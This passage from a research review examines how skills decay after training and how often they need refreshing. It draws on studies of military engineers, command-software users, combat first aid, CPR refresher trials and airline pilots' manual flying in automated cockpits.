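The engineers also took the hands-on tests right after an instructor had shown them each task, so their scores measure relearning, which may not have lasted. Wisher and colleagues warn that a soldier who copies an instructor may be unable to do the task minutes later. No one tested the engineers' hands-on skill before the course, so the exercise can't show how well they would have done without it.

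"Time away" is also a doubtful measure for people who had done only initial training. They belonged to the National Guard or Army Reserve, and the researchers couldn't find out how much engineering they had done there since that training.

Wisher and colleagues concluded that the Army should consider people who had been out for up to three years, not just the most recent leavers, and should take aptitude and prior service into account. A company that might need its former manual operators, as Norsk Hydro did after its ransomware attack, could reasonably do the same. A long-serving operator who retired three years ago may be a better choice than someone who took the training course last year and never did the job. But this applies only to failures that leave days for retraining.

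### Command software

Most Army studies concern weapons and equipment, but a few cover work at a screen. Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues (2007), in *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course*, tested 54 infantry captains on a digital command system that shows friendly and enemy units on a map and carries messages. The captains took a two-day course, did 13 tasks on the system, and repeated them eight weeks later without having used it in between.

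The captains completed 72 percent of the tasks without error after the course and 62 percent eight weeks later. The shares who could create a route, set up an address group and keep the map centered on their own position each fell by about 20 percentage points or more. The share who could send a free-text message hardly fell, perhaps because the task resembles sending email.

The average score on a written test barely changed, from 40 percent to 38. In *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, a conference paper on the same captains, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) point out that the captains had known so little after the course that they had little to forget. Most of what they did forget was arbitrary detail. On a four-choice question about the maximum size of a message, 69 percent answered correctly after the course and 24 percent eight weeks later, which is no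 better than guessing.

Beginners under pressure would probably lose more than the captains did, because nearly three-quarters of the captains had used the system in combat, and they had no time limit and could open its help pages. Goodwin and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Sanders on an older system of the same kind. After 30 days, the number of soldiers who met the standard had fallen by 52 percent for drawing map overlays and by 23 percent for sending reports.

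Part of the contrast comes from the measure, since Sanders counted people who fell below a pass mark and Goodwin and colleagues averaged scores.

The captains' results are probably the closest military research comes to skilled office work. They suggest that people remember the parts of a program that resemble what they do every day and forget settings and menu paths within weeks. Nobody tested what happens to judgment, such as deciding where the route should go.

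### Combat first aid

*Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months* (Landman, de Vries and Binsch, 2022) followed 40 Dutch soldiers after a course of three or four weeks in treating combat injuries. Each soldier treated a medical mannequin in two 20-minute scenarios right after the course, and again two and six months later. One scenario involved a bullet or knife wound through the chest, and the other a limb lost in an explosion. An instructor scored the soldiers' actions. Military medical experts had classed an action as critical if getting it wrong could directly kill the patient.

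| | After the course | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical actions done correctly | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| Other actions done correctly | 72% | 62% | 59% |

Landman and colleagues describe the loss on critical actions as 14 percent of the starting level, well below the 30 to 60 percent that a review of safety-critical jobs had found at six months. The same loss looks severe in standard deviations. Scores after the course had a standard deviation of 8 points, so the drop of almost 12 points gives a *d* of about −1.45, twice the average loss of accuracy at six months in the pooled studies of motor skills. The number of critical errors, which is easier to interpret, rose from 3.4 to 5.8 per scenario.

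The soldiers would probably have lost more without any testing or review during the six months. They all took the test at two months, and half of them read or practiced the material at least twice. The two-month scores are less certain than the others because a different instructor gave them, and the two instructors' scores agreed only fairly well.

About half the soldiers had taken a newer version of the course, in which they filmed themselves practicing and decided with an instructor what to work on next. These soldiers worked faster than those who had taken the classroom version. They also did better on the non-critical actions right after the course, but that advantage was gone within two months. The two groups did about equally well on critical actions throughout.

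Landman and colleagues recommend an extra refresher within two months of the course, perhaps as part of other exercises in the soldier's own unit. They did not test one, so the timing is a judgment based on how early the decline began. It is consistent with the theories that the first refresher should come soon. These soldiers also needed more initial training, because a refresher that only restored their end-of-course performance would still leave them making more than three potentially fatal errors per patient.

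## Resuscitation trials that compare refresher frequencies

The Dutch soldiers all followed much the same schedule, so their results can't show whether another schedule would have worked better. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different refresher schedules. The most useful trials of this kind concern cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep blood and oxygen moving after someone's heart stops.

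CPR is a good model for a fallback skill because most people who learn it rarely use it, and they have no time to relearn it when they do. Only about one child in a thousand admitted to hospital has a cardiac arrest there, according to *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues, 2022), a review of CPR retraining for staff who treat children. CPR is also easy to score without relying on an instructor's opinion, because sensors in a training manikin record how deep and fast the compressions are and whether the chest comes back up fully. Even monthly sessions are practical, because a nurse can practice for two minutes during a shift on a manikin kept on a cart in the ward.

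### After a single course

Staff typically take a CPR course and repeat it after one or two years. Skills often decay within three months, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the education chapter of its resuscitation guidelines.

How fast skills fade varies a great deal between studies. In a 2015 trial that Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues summarize, Braun and colleagues had 42 pediatric residents repeat a simulated emergency until they mastered it, which took one to two hours. Each resident then took one retest, after two, four or six months. The share still performing at that level was 92 percent after two months, 71 percent after four and 56 percent after six, though each figure comes from only about 14 people.

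AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, report a far worse result from 265 nurses at a cancer center in Jordan. All of them passed a skills test right after a standard course. Each nurse took the test again only once, after one, three or six months, so earlier retests could not inflate the later scores. Most failed:

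| Time since the course | Critical-care nurses who passed | General-ward nurses who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 26% |
| 3 months | 27% | 8% |
| 6 months | 17% | 9% |

A nurse who missed any required item failed the test, but everyone had passed the same test on the day of the course. Passing right after instruction is evidently a poor predictor of performance over the following month. Braun's residents may have done better because they had to keep practicing until they mastered the task.

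AL-Helih and colleagues tested whether critical-care nurses, who presumably see more emergencies, retain CPR skills better than ward nurses. The ward nurses did significantly worse at three and six months than at one month, while the critical-care nurses stayed at about the same low level throughout. The researchers didn't record how often either group gave real CPR, and the critical-care nurses were younger and less experienced, so the comparison can't show whether exposure to emergencies preserves the skill. But the critical-care nurses' low scores do show that working in critical care is no substitute for refreshers.

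*The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites more optimistic figures, with average retention of 90 percent after one month, 74 percent after 18 months, 62 percent after 30 and 61 percent after 42. These figures come from Saad and colleagues' 2019 cross-sectional study of 205 medical students, which compared different students at different intervals and did not follow anyone for three and a half years. The students with the longest intervals may also have been further into their clinical training and have used CPR in the meantime.

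The percentages are averages, so they don't show how many students could still give adequate CPR. Liu and colleagues also cite the study for a suggestion to retrain people after 18 to 24 months, to keep them at or above 70 percent of the skill. It is suitable only if 70 percent is good enough, and the nurses' results are a strong reason to choose a different interval.

Some of what looks like decay is skill that people never acquired. *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested 118 healthcare students right after two hours of instruction and 30 minutes of practice, and only 27 percent passed. For the other 73 percent, the first refresher was a continuation of their initial training.

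### Trials of fixed intervals

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues ran the most direct test of refresher frequency in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019). They randomly assigned nurses to practice every month, every three months, every six months or once a year, and analyzed results from 167 of them. In each session, a nurse gave two minutes of CPR while a screen showed compression quality and a coach commented. The nurse repeated this until the CPR was excellent, up to three attempts in total. CPR counted as excellent if at least 90 percent of compressions were 50 to 60 millimeters deep, came at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute and fully released the chest.

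After a year, 58 percent of the nurses who practiced monthly could give excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who practiced every three months, 21 percent of those who practiced every six months and 15 percent of those who practiced once a year. Even with monthly practice, about four in ten nurses missed the standard.

The monthly group also had several times as many practice sessions as the others, so the trial can't separate the effect of shorter gaps from the effect of more practice. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing a schedule, because monthly sessions provide both. Dropout is a bigger concern. The American Heart Association notes that more frequent sessions reduced attendance, and Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues put the dropout from monthly retraining at up to 50 percent. If half of the monthly group left and none of them could have given excellent CPR, the share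 of the original group who could would be 29 percent, hardly better than the three-month result. That is the worst case, but a hospital whose nurses skip half their sessions still shouldn't expect to reach 58 percent.

Lin and colleagues published a similar trial in 2018 with 87 staff who treat children. One group was assigned to practice with feedback at least once a month, which 85 percent did, and the other had conventional yearly training. According to the review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues, 72 percent of the monthly group gave excellent CPR after a year, compared with 20 percent of the yearly group. The trial compared only two schedules, so it can't show how far apart the sessions could be before the benefit disappears.

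Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave 475 nursing students at ten American schools the same amount of practice, four sessions each, but spaced the sessions either a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Each session began with a test of 60 compressions and 12 breaths with a bag and mask, without feedback. The students then watched short videos and practiced with feedback. A computer scored compressions and breaths separately from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 75. The table shows the average scores on the opening tests of the first and fourth sessions. By the fourth session, 396 students remained.

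| Gap between sessions | Compressions, 1st session | Compressions, 4th session | Breaths, 1st session | Breaths, 4th session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 7 days | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 30 days | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 90 days | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All the students already held a certificate in basic life support, yet the average student began well below the pass mark. At the fourth session, those who trained daily scored best. But they took the test one day after their previous practice, while the students on the 90-day schedule took it three months after theirs. The scores therefore reflect both how much the students had learned and how much time they had to forget it.

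Refresher sessions every 90 days gave fairly encouraging results. Compression scores at the start of each session rose from 60 to 69, then 72, then 81, so on average the students gained more in each short session than they lost over the next three months.

The daily and weekly groups' early lead did not last. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, retested the students after a further gap, usually of three or six months. The students who had trained daily or weekly had become worse at both skills, while those who had trained monthly or quarterly had not, and the groups no longer differed significantly. Oermann and colleagues suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and later spacing them months apart. Theories of forgetting also support widening the gaps in this way for a skill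 that people might need on any day.

The follow-up also compared refreshers every three months with those every six months. After a year, both groups had average compression scores above the pass mark. Students on the three-month schedule scored higher, by 0.36 standard deviations for compressions and 0.53 for breaths.

Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no such difference. They assigned medical students in São Paulo to train every three or every six months, and 43 of them took the test at six months. The median overall score was 98 percent in both groups, and the researchers concluded that a six-month interval may be enough. (They also describe Lin's trial as finding little difference between its groups, which doesn't fit the figures above.)

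In another trial, refreshers made no measurable difference. Waldolf, Dion and colleagues (2023), in *The timing of booster sessions may not improve resuscitation skill retention*, gave staff at four hospitals in Ottawa a ten-minute refresher three weeks after a course, eight weeks after it, or not at all. Four months after the course, the 73 people who completed the trial scored about the same in every group, between 9.5 and 10.2 out of 13. Their scores had been slightly lower right after the course, so the trial could not show whether refreshers prevent a decline.

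### Why the results differ

One reason for Silva's result is that the students could see the manikin's feedback during the six-month test. In their initial session, the median score was 60 percent without the feedback display and 95 percent with it, though some of that gain may have come from repeating the task. The six-month test therefore mainly measured how well the students could follow a display, and only the best of up to three attempts counted.

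Silva and colleagues say they left the display on because doctors and students at their hospital regularly resuscitate patients with a device that gives live feedback. But only 3 of the 43 students had ever used one on a real patient. A test of a fallback skill should include a job aid only if people will have that aid in the emergency.

These students had also used the skill in the six months before the trial, typically giving CPR two or three times to real patients and three times in simulations.

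The trials also differ in how good the CPR had to be. In Silva's trial, the median student got the depth right on about 77 percent of compressions. Anderson's standard required 90 percent, so at least half of the students in each of Silva's groups would have failed it, even though their median overall score was 98. When a lenient scale puts nearly everyone close to the top, a better schedule can't raise scores much.

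An overall score can also hide decay by averaging in things that people don't forget. In the 2020 trial by Oermann and colleagues, students placed their hands correctly and released the chest fully on more than 90 percent of compressions in every session, but they kept to the right rate on fewer than half at the start and on 62 to 73 percent by the fourth session. Garcia-Jorda and colleagues found a similar pattern in 194 hospital staff, according to the review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues. The score for rate fell from 97 percent after training to 66 percent one to three months later, while the scores for depth and release stayed at 94 percent or higher. Rate may be harder to retain because nothing about a patient's chest shows how fast to press it, just as howitzer crews forgot the steps for which the equipment gave no cue.

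Waldolf's checklist had a similar weakness. Five of its 13 points concerned the defibrillator, as did most of the instructors' feedback in the refreshers. Checklist scores rose over the four months, but people took longer to deliver a shock, about 120 seconds compared with 113 right after the course. The test after the course may also have served as a refresher for the group that wasn't supposed to get one.

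Small samples explain much of the rest. Silva and colleagues planned their trial to detect only a large effect, and ended with 23 people on one schedule and 20 on the other. Waldolf's smallest group had 16 people. In Anderson's trial, the results were 26 percent for three months and 21 percent for six. To have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small, researchers would need about 1,100 people on each schedule. The small trials therefore can't show that six months is as good as three. The larger follow-up by Oermann and colleagues slightly favors three months.

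### Retraining people when a test shows the need

Any fixed schedule gives some people more practice than they need and others too little. In their follow-up, Oermann and colleagues put a third group of students on personal schedules. Software based on the same kind of model as the Predictive Performance Equation used each student's past compression scores to predict the next ones. A student who wasn't yet reliably scoring above 75 came back after a week. Otherwise, the software scheduled the next session for the day it predicted the student's score would fall to 75, or for six months later if that came first.

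These students averaged 3.3 sessions over the year and did about as well as those on the three-month schedule, who had four. About half needed the minimum of two sessions, while 14 percent needed five or more. Their compression scores varied less than those of either fixed group, so fewer students were far below the pass mark, which arguably matters more for a fallback skill than a higher average does.

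The results warrant caution because the software ignored the scores for breaths, which students found harder. Also, only 225 of the original 475 students finished the year, mostly because the others had graduated. Laerdal, which makes the manikin, funded the study, and three of the five researchers are inventors on the software's patents.

Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no software. After most of their 118 students failed the first test in infant CPR, they asked everyone to retake it a month later without practicing first. Students who failed got up to six minutes of practice and re-evaluation with feedback, then returned the next month. Once they passed in two consecutive months, students counted as competent and had no more sessions until a final test.

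| Became competent after | Gap before the final test | Passed the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9–10 months | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| 2 months | 8–9 months | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| 3 months | 7–8 months | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| 4 months | 6–7 months | 8 of 10 (80%) |

In total, 67 of the 78 people who took the final test passed, or 86 percent. Another 14 had become competent but dropped out before the test. Even if all 14 had taken it and failed, the pass rate would have been 73 percent.

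This is far better than the Jordanian nurses did after one month, probably because the students had to pass twice, a month apart, before they could stop practicing. The second pass showed that they had retained the skill, which a test at the end of a course can't show. The method also gives practice to the people who need it. Of the students who completed the study, 90 percent became competent within four months, with at most 28 minutes of practice after the course.

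The study had no comparison group, however, so some of these students might have done as well on a fixed schedule. Its standard was also easier than Anderson's. Students only needed an average depth and rate within the target range, so someone who alternated between pressing too deep and too shallow could pass.

Letting people decide when to practice seems to work less well. In a 2019 trial included in the review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues, Chang and colleagues let 920 healthcare staff do two-minute infant CPR practice sessions as often as they liked. The staff averaged about two sessions each over four months, and displaying their results on a leaderboard did not increase that number.

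### Current guidance and the quality of the evidence

The American Heart Association gives its strongest grade of recommendation to booster sessions, which are short refreshers after a conventional course, based on seven randomized trials that compared boosters every one to six months with none. It makes a weaker recommendation that it is reasonable to replace the single course with several shorter sessions spread over weeks or months. No study has compared the two formats directly for basic life support. The association's guidelines list the best interval as an open question. Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* also advise trainers to use spaced learning, along with devices that give live feedback.

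The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the evidence on which national councils base their guidelines, last fully reviewed spaced learning in 2020 and updated that review in 2022. Its 2025 education chapter, *Education, Implementation, and Teams* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), lists spaced learning among the topics that ILCOR did not review that year.

Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that people generally retain CPR better after spaced training than after a single session. Lee judged three of the ten randomized trials to have a low risk of bias and had some concerns about the other seven. All ten non-randomized studies had a moderate risk.

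Two of the three trials rated at low risk of bias are Oermann's. That rating seems generous for the follow-up, which lost more than half its students. Lee lists the 2020 trial as a comparison of spaced with massed training, although all four groups had spaced sessions. The review also leaves out the trials by Anderson and Lin. Its conclusion is probably right, but it doesn't help much in choosing between intervals of one month and three months.

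### Whether patients benefit

None of these comparisons of refresher schedules measured patient survival. The evidence on patients comes from observational studies, in which hospitals that train more may also differ in other ways. The American Heart Association describes one study in which infant mortality fell after staff began weekly boosters of three to five minutes in newborn resuscitation. In a study by Andreatta and colleagues, included in the review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues, survival rose to about 50 percent as a children's hospital held more mock emergencies. Other improvements at the hospital during those years could also have raised survival.

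Better scores on a manikin don't always carry over to patients. Donoghue and colleagues had 253 emergency staff practice every three months and also recorded their compressions on real patients. According to the same review, scores improved in the practice sessions, but compression depth in real emergencies did not.

Ambulance crews provide the clearest evidence that recent use matters. In a study that the American Heart Association cites, patients were less likely to survive if the crew had not treated a cardiac arrest in the past six months than if it had treated one in the past month. Survival also rose with the number of arrests a crew had handled in the previous three years, but years on the job made no difference. Treating a patient involves much more than a two-minute drill, so these results don't show that drills could replace real cases.

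### Tasks that begin with a diagnosis

CPR is short and nearly the same every time. At 110 compressions a minute, a nurse repeats one movement 220 times in a two-minute session, with feedback throughout. An operator practicing a manual restart may complete the procedure only once in a much longer session. A monthly two-minute drill is therefore a better model for practicing a brief physical task, such as closing a valve by hand, than for practicing a long procedure.

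Many fallback tasks also begin with working out what has gone wrong. The trials mostly leave this out, even for CPR. In both of Oermann's trials, students practiced compressions and breaths as separate skills, not as part of a response to an emergency. In a few minutes, someone can practice most of the movements that compressions require, but can practice diagnosing only one fault, which probably won't be the one that occurs.

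Advanced resuscitation courses come closer to such tasks, because staff have to recognize what is wrong with the patient and choose a treatment. The American Heart Association found no studies of booster sessions for its advanced courses for adults or children. The review by Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues includes a small trial of broader resuscitation training, in which Jani and colleagues gave some of 24 pediatric residents a practice session after four months. At eight months, those residents did better than the others, but their skills had declined before and after the session, so four months was apparently too long a gap for skills like these.

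## Manual flying skill among pilots of automated aircraft

Airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience and keep working in the same cockpit while automation does most of the flying. Studies of pilots are therefore evidence of how well people keep a skill built over years once they mostly watch a machine do the work.

### What the automation does

Pilots take off by hand and usually land by hand, taking over from the autopilot a few minutes before touchdown. For the rest of the flight they rely on automated systems, which *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes. The flight director calculates which way to steer and displays it as a command. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight management computer holds the whole route, which the crew enters before departure,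 and starts each new leg when the aircraft reaches the next waypoint. A warning system monitors the instruments, reports failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

Without these systems, a pilot flies on "raw data", which means reading speed, altitude and heading from separate instruments, working out the correction and making it. The pilot also has to follow the route on a chart, tune in radio beacons and notice when an instrument is wrong.

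Pilots have two ways to keep these skills in use. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then. They are also supposed to check the computer's work as it goes along, for example by estimating for themselves where the descent should begin, but this exercises only the mental skills, not the steering.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year. All had practiced raw-data flying and beacon navigation thoroughly when they first learned to fly. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two sometimes turned both off, and none practiced navigating by beacon.

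To test handling, the researchers had each pilot fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away without landing. The pilots flew each phase by hand, once with the flight director and once without it. They also flew the arrival on autopilot. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale.

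On the arrival, the pilots missed 13 of 144 assignments on raw data, 16 with the flight director and 5 on autopilot, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They had more trouble in the missed approach, the busiest phase, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The worse result is for raw data in the paper's table, as one would expect, but the two are reversed in its text. The researchers concluded that handling was rusty but largely intact.

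The pilots then flew all three phases using beacons and charts instead of the flight management computer. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
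| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterward | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all of the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four of the pilots read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it.

Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings and made instruments fail. In the first failure the altimeter lagged, and in the second the heading indicator was wrong, but both times other instruments were still correct. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

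| | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots nearly always noticed a problem, and most eventually worked out what it was, but often only after the aircraft had strayed. During the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust.

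Casner told Inside Science that people learn hand-eye skills, such as tying shoes, by repetition and then tend to keep them, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. Similarly, in early experiments, people kept control skills for months but forgot procedures.

Diagnosis can plausibly fade while handling remains, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than its reputation suggests. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and no comparison group flew without automation. The researchers inferred retention from the pilots' performance in the experiment, and the navigation test may have been harder than the handling test. Recent practice could also explain part of the difference, because most of the pilots hand-flew at least occasionally, while none had recently navigated by beacon.

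Some of the pilots' weakness in diagnosis may not be the result of skill decay. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, these pilots had never acquired a general skill at diagnosis.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight took up 20 percent of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5 percent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that paying attention to what the computer is doing may preserve the skill. But with only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere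 from about 0.1 to 0.8, and pilots whose minds wander may also be less careful in other ways. An airline shouldn't count attentive monitoring as practice until someone has tested whether it works.

### Recent hand flying and a lifetime of it

Ebbatson (2009) examined handling much more closely in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline right after a routine license check. They flew a simulated approach on raw data and then a missed approach, with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner rated each pilot, and the simulator recorded the flight path and every control movement.

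The examiners judged that 78 percent of the pilots had desirable handling skill and 22 percent had tolerable but notably weaker skill. All the pilots had just passed the license check. Seventy-seven percent thought that flying automated aircraft had made their own skill worse.

Performance was significantly related to the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month, which averaged three, but not to total flying hours. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand held a steadier airspeed on the approach (correlation −0.44 between hand-flown approaches and variation in speed) and tended to make smaller control movements, but they did not track the approach path significantly better.

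Ebbatson concluded that recent hand flying matters more than total hand flying over a career, but his statistics support this less well than the thesis implies. His reported probabilities match a one-sided test for recent flying and a stricter two-sided test for career flying. With the two-sided test for both, recent hand flying is related to 5 of roughly 70 measures and career hand flying to 6, and chance alone would produce three or four in each case. The link with airspeed still deserves attention, because poor speed control often contributes to handling accidents. A better test of the general claim would need pilots who differed more in how much they flew, and Ebbatson recommended repeating the study on long-haul crews.

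### Short-haul and long-haul crews

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, did roughly that. They compared 126 pilots of one European airline, whose rostering department picked them at random. That matters because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer for a test of hand flying. The pilots belonged to four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
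|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24 |

In a simulated approach to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The pilots had to finish the approach on raw data in a gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The researchers measured how far each pilot strayed from the localizer, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway, and the glideslope, a beam that marks the correct angle of descent. The cockpit display shows these deviations in units called dots.

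Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet predicted precision best, and recent practice predicted it better than total hours or years since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives figures for the same pilots. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, typical deviations from the localizer were 0.12 to 0.15 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.24 to 0.28 dots for long-haul pilots, depending on steering style. Deviations from the glideslope were about 0.17 dots for short-haul pilots and 0.31 to 0.41 dots for long-haul pilots. The long-haul pilots' errors were roughly twice as large on both measures.

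The title *Stirring the Pot* refers to moving the stick in two directions at once, which instructors on these aircraft advise against. Long-haul pilots made more stick movements overall than short-haul pilots, and they also did this more. Below 270 feet, they did it about three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for short-haul pilots. Bainbridge described the same sign of lost skill in plant operators.

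Larger errors matter most if they take a pilot outside the permitted limits. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The licensing standard allows a deviation of at most one dot at any moment. Seven captains (26 percent) and two first officers (7 percent) exceeded it. With only nine failures, some of that gap could be due to chance, but the captains' average deviations were also clearly larger.

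These captains were still landing an aircraft about once every nine days. A landing usually includes only a few minutes of hand flying, often with the flight director on, so it is poor practice for a whole approach on raw data. Drill planners should count how often people practice the fallback task itself, excluding similar tasks.

### How handling can be both intact and eroded

Casner and colleagues found pilots' handling mostly intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found it eroded. Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each study scored errors. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only if the needle reached the end of its scale, which is beyond the one-dot licensing limit, so their test would miss a doubling of small errors. Most of Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul captains would also have passed by that standard. Their largest deviations averaged about 0.65 dots to the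 right of the localizer and 0.8 dots above the glideslope.

The pilots also differed between the studies. Casner's were paid volunteers, and most kept up some hand flying. In Haslbeck's study, the airline chose the pilots.

The findings on airspeed are quite consistent across the studies. Airspeed was the measure of tracking most closely related to recent practice in the approach flown in Ebbatson's study, and speed errors were the most common handling errors in Casner's experiment. Holding a speed may depend on thinking as much as on coordination. In interviews, expert pilots told Ebbatson that they predict how the aircraft will respond and act early, which leaves them more attention for other tasks. A pilot who has lost some of that foresight has to watch the airspeed indicator and correct errors after they appear. If this is right, hand flying depends on both hand-eye and cognitive skill,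 and speed control may be the first part of it to suffer.

Either result may matter for a fallback skill, depending on the conditions. Rusty handling is good enough if a pilot only needs to land safely in good weather. Gusts and low cloud leave less room for error, and a pilot who is also working out which instrument has failed has less attention for steering. None of these experiments measured precision and diagnosis together under such demanding conditions.

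### Differences between the groups

In all these studies, the researchers tested each pilot on a single occasion. They compared pilots who already flew more with pilots who already flew less, and did not assign pilots to either group.

In Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison, pilots who differed in practice also flew different aircraft. Short-haul crews flew the Airbus A320 and long-haul crews the A340, which is more than four times as heavy and lands faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the A340's greater inertia may even help in gusts. Still, Haslbeck and Hoermann accept that they can't cleanly separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft, especially for stick movements. Testing both groups in the same simulator wouldn't separate the effects either, because one group would be flying an unfamiliar aircraft.

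Age is less of a problem in the study of 126 pilots, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had far more recent practice. In the comparison of extremes, by contrast, the captains were 20 years older than the first officers. Their last two simulator sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practiced manual flying, so a recent refresher may explain some of the first officers' advantage.

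Ebbatson's results are hard to interpret because pilots partly decide when to switch the automation off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often because they enjoy it or feel safe. Some of the pilots he interviewed called the decision a catch-22, because hand flying risks straying outside the limits but avoiding it lets the skill decay. If weaker pilots avoid hand flying, practice and skill will be correlated even if practice has no effect on skill.

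In an older study that bears more directly on automation, Veillette (1995) compared airline pilots used to automated cockpits with pilots used to conventional ones. The first group strayed further from the ideal path when flying by hand. Here too, some of the difference may date from training. According to Friedrich (2021), Veillette also warned that pilots who start out in a highly automated cockpit may never develop much manual skill. A refresher would not be enough to fix this problem, called never-skilling, because refreshers are meant to restore skills that pilots once had.

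### Assigned practice and long breaks

In a 1974 experiment that Gawron describes, Sitterley gave people one of three kinds of practice or none, then tested their ability to land a simulated spacecraft after four months. People given static rehearsal, which needs no moving display, had no crash landings and no significant loss of skill. This suggests that simple practice can sometimes preserve a difficult landing skill, though the task was a single, well-defined maneuver and didn't involve years of working with an autopilot.

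In a 1967 military study that Gawron also describes, Caines and Dainoff looked at something closer to a drill program. They compared 176 pilots, some with regular flying duties and some who did only "proficiency flying" to keep their skills up. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from takeoff to navigation and landing, and those who had spent two years or more on proficiency flying did worse than those who had spent less. Deficiencies were most common in tasks that required pilots to take in information quickly while working the controls. Limited practice evidently did not keep these pilots at the standard of those with regular flying duties. The pilots weren't randomly assigned, however, and the study had no group who stopped flying altogether, so it can't show how much the proficiency flights helped.

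In 1973, Wilson tested 15 naval aviators on simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those who were current, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. This fits a decline that slows with time, but a sample of 15 could easily miss a further drop in skill.

### Accidents and official concern

In one accident that Ebbatson describes, the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England. They forgot to select the flight director's approach mode, were slightly too high as a result, and switched the flight director off. The pilot then could not stabilize the aircraft, which lost too much speed, landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor.

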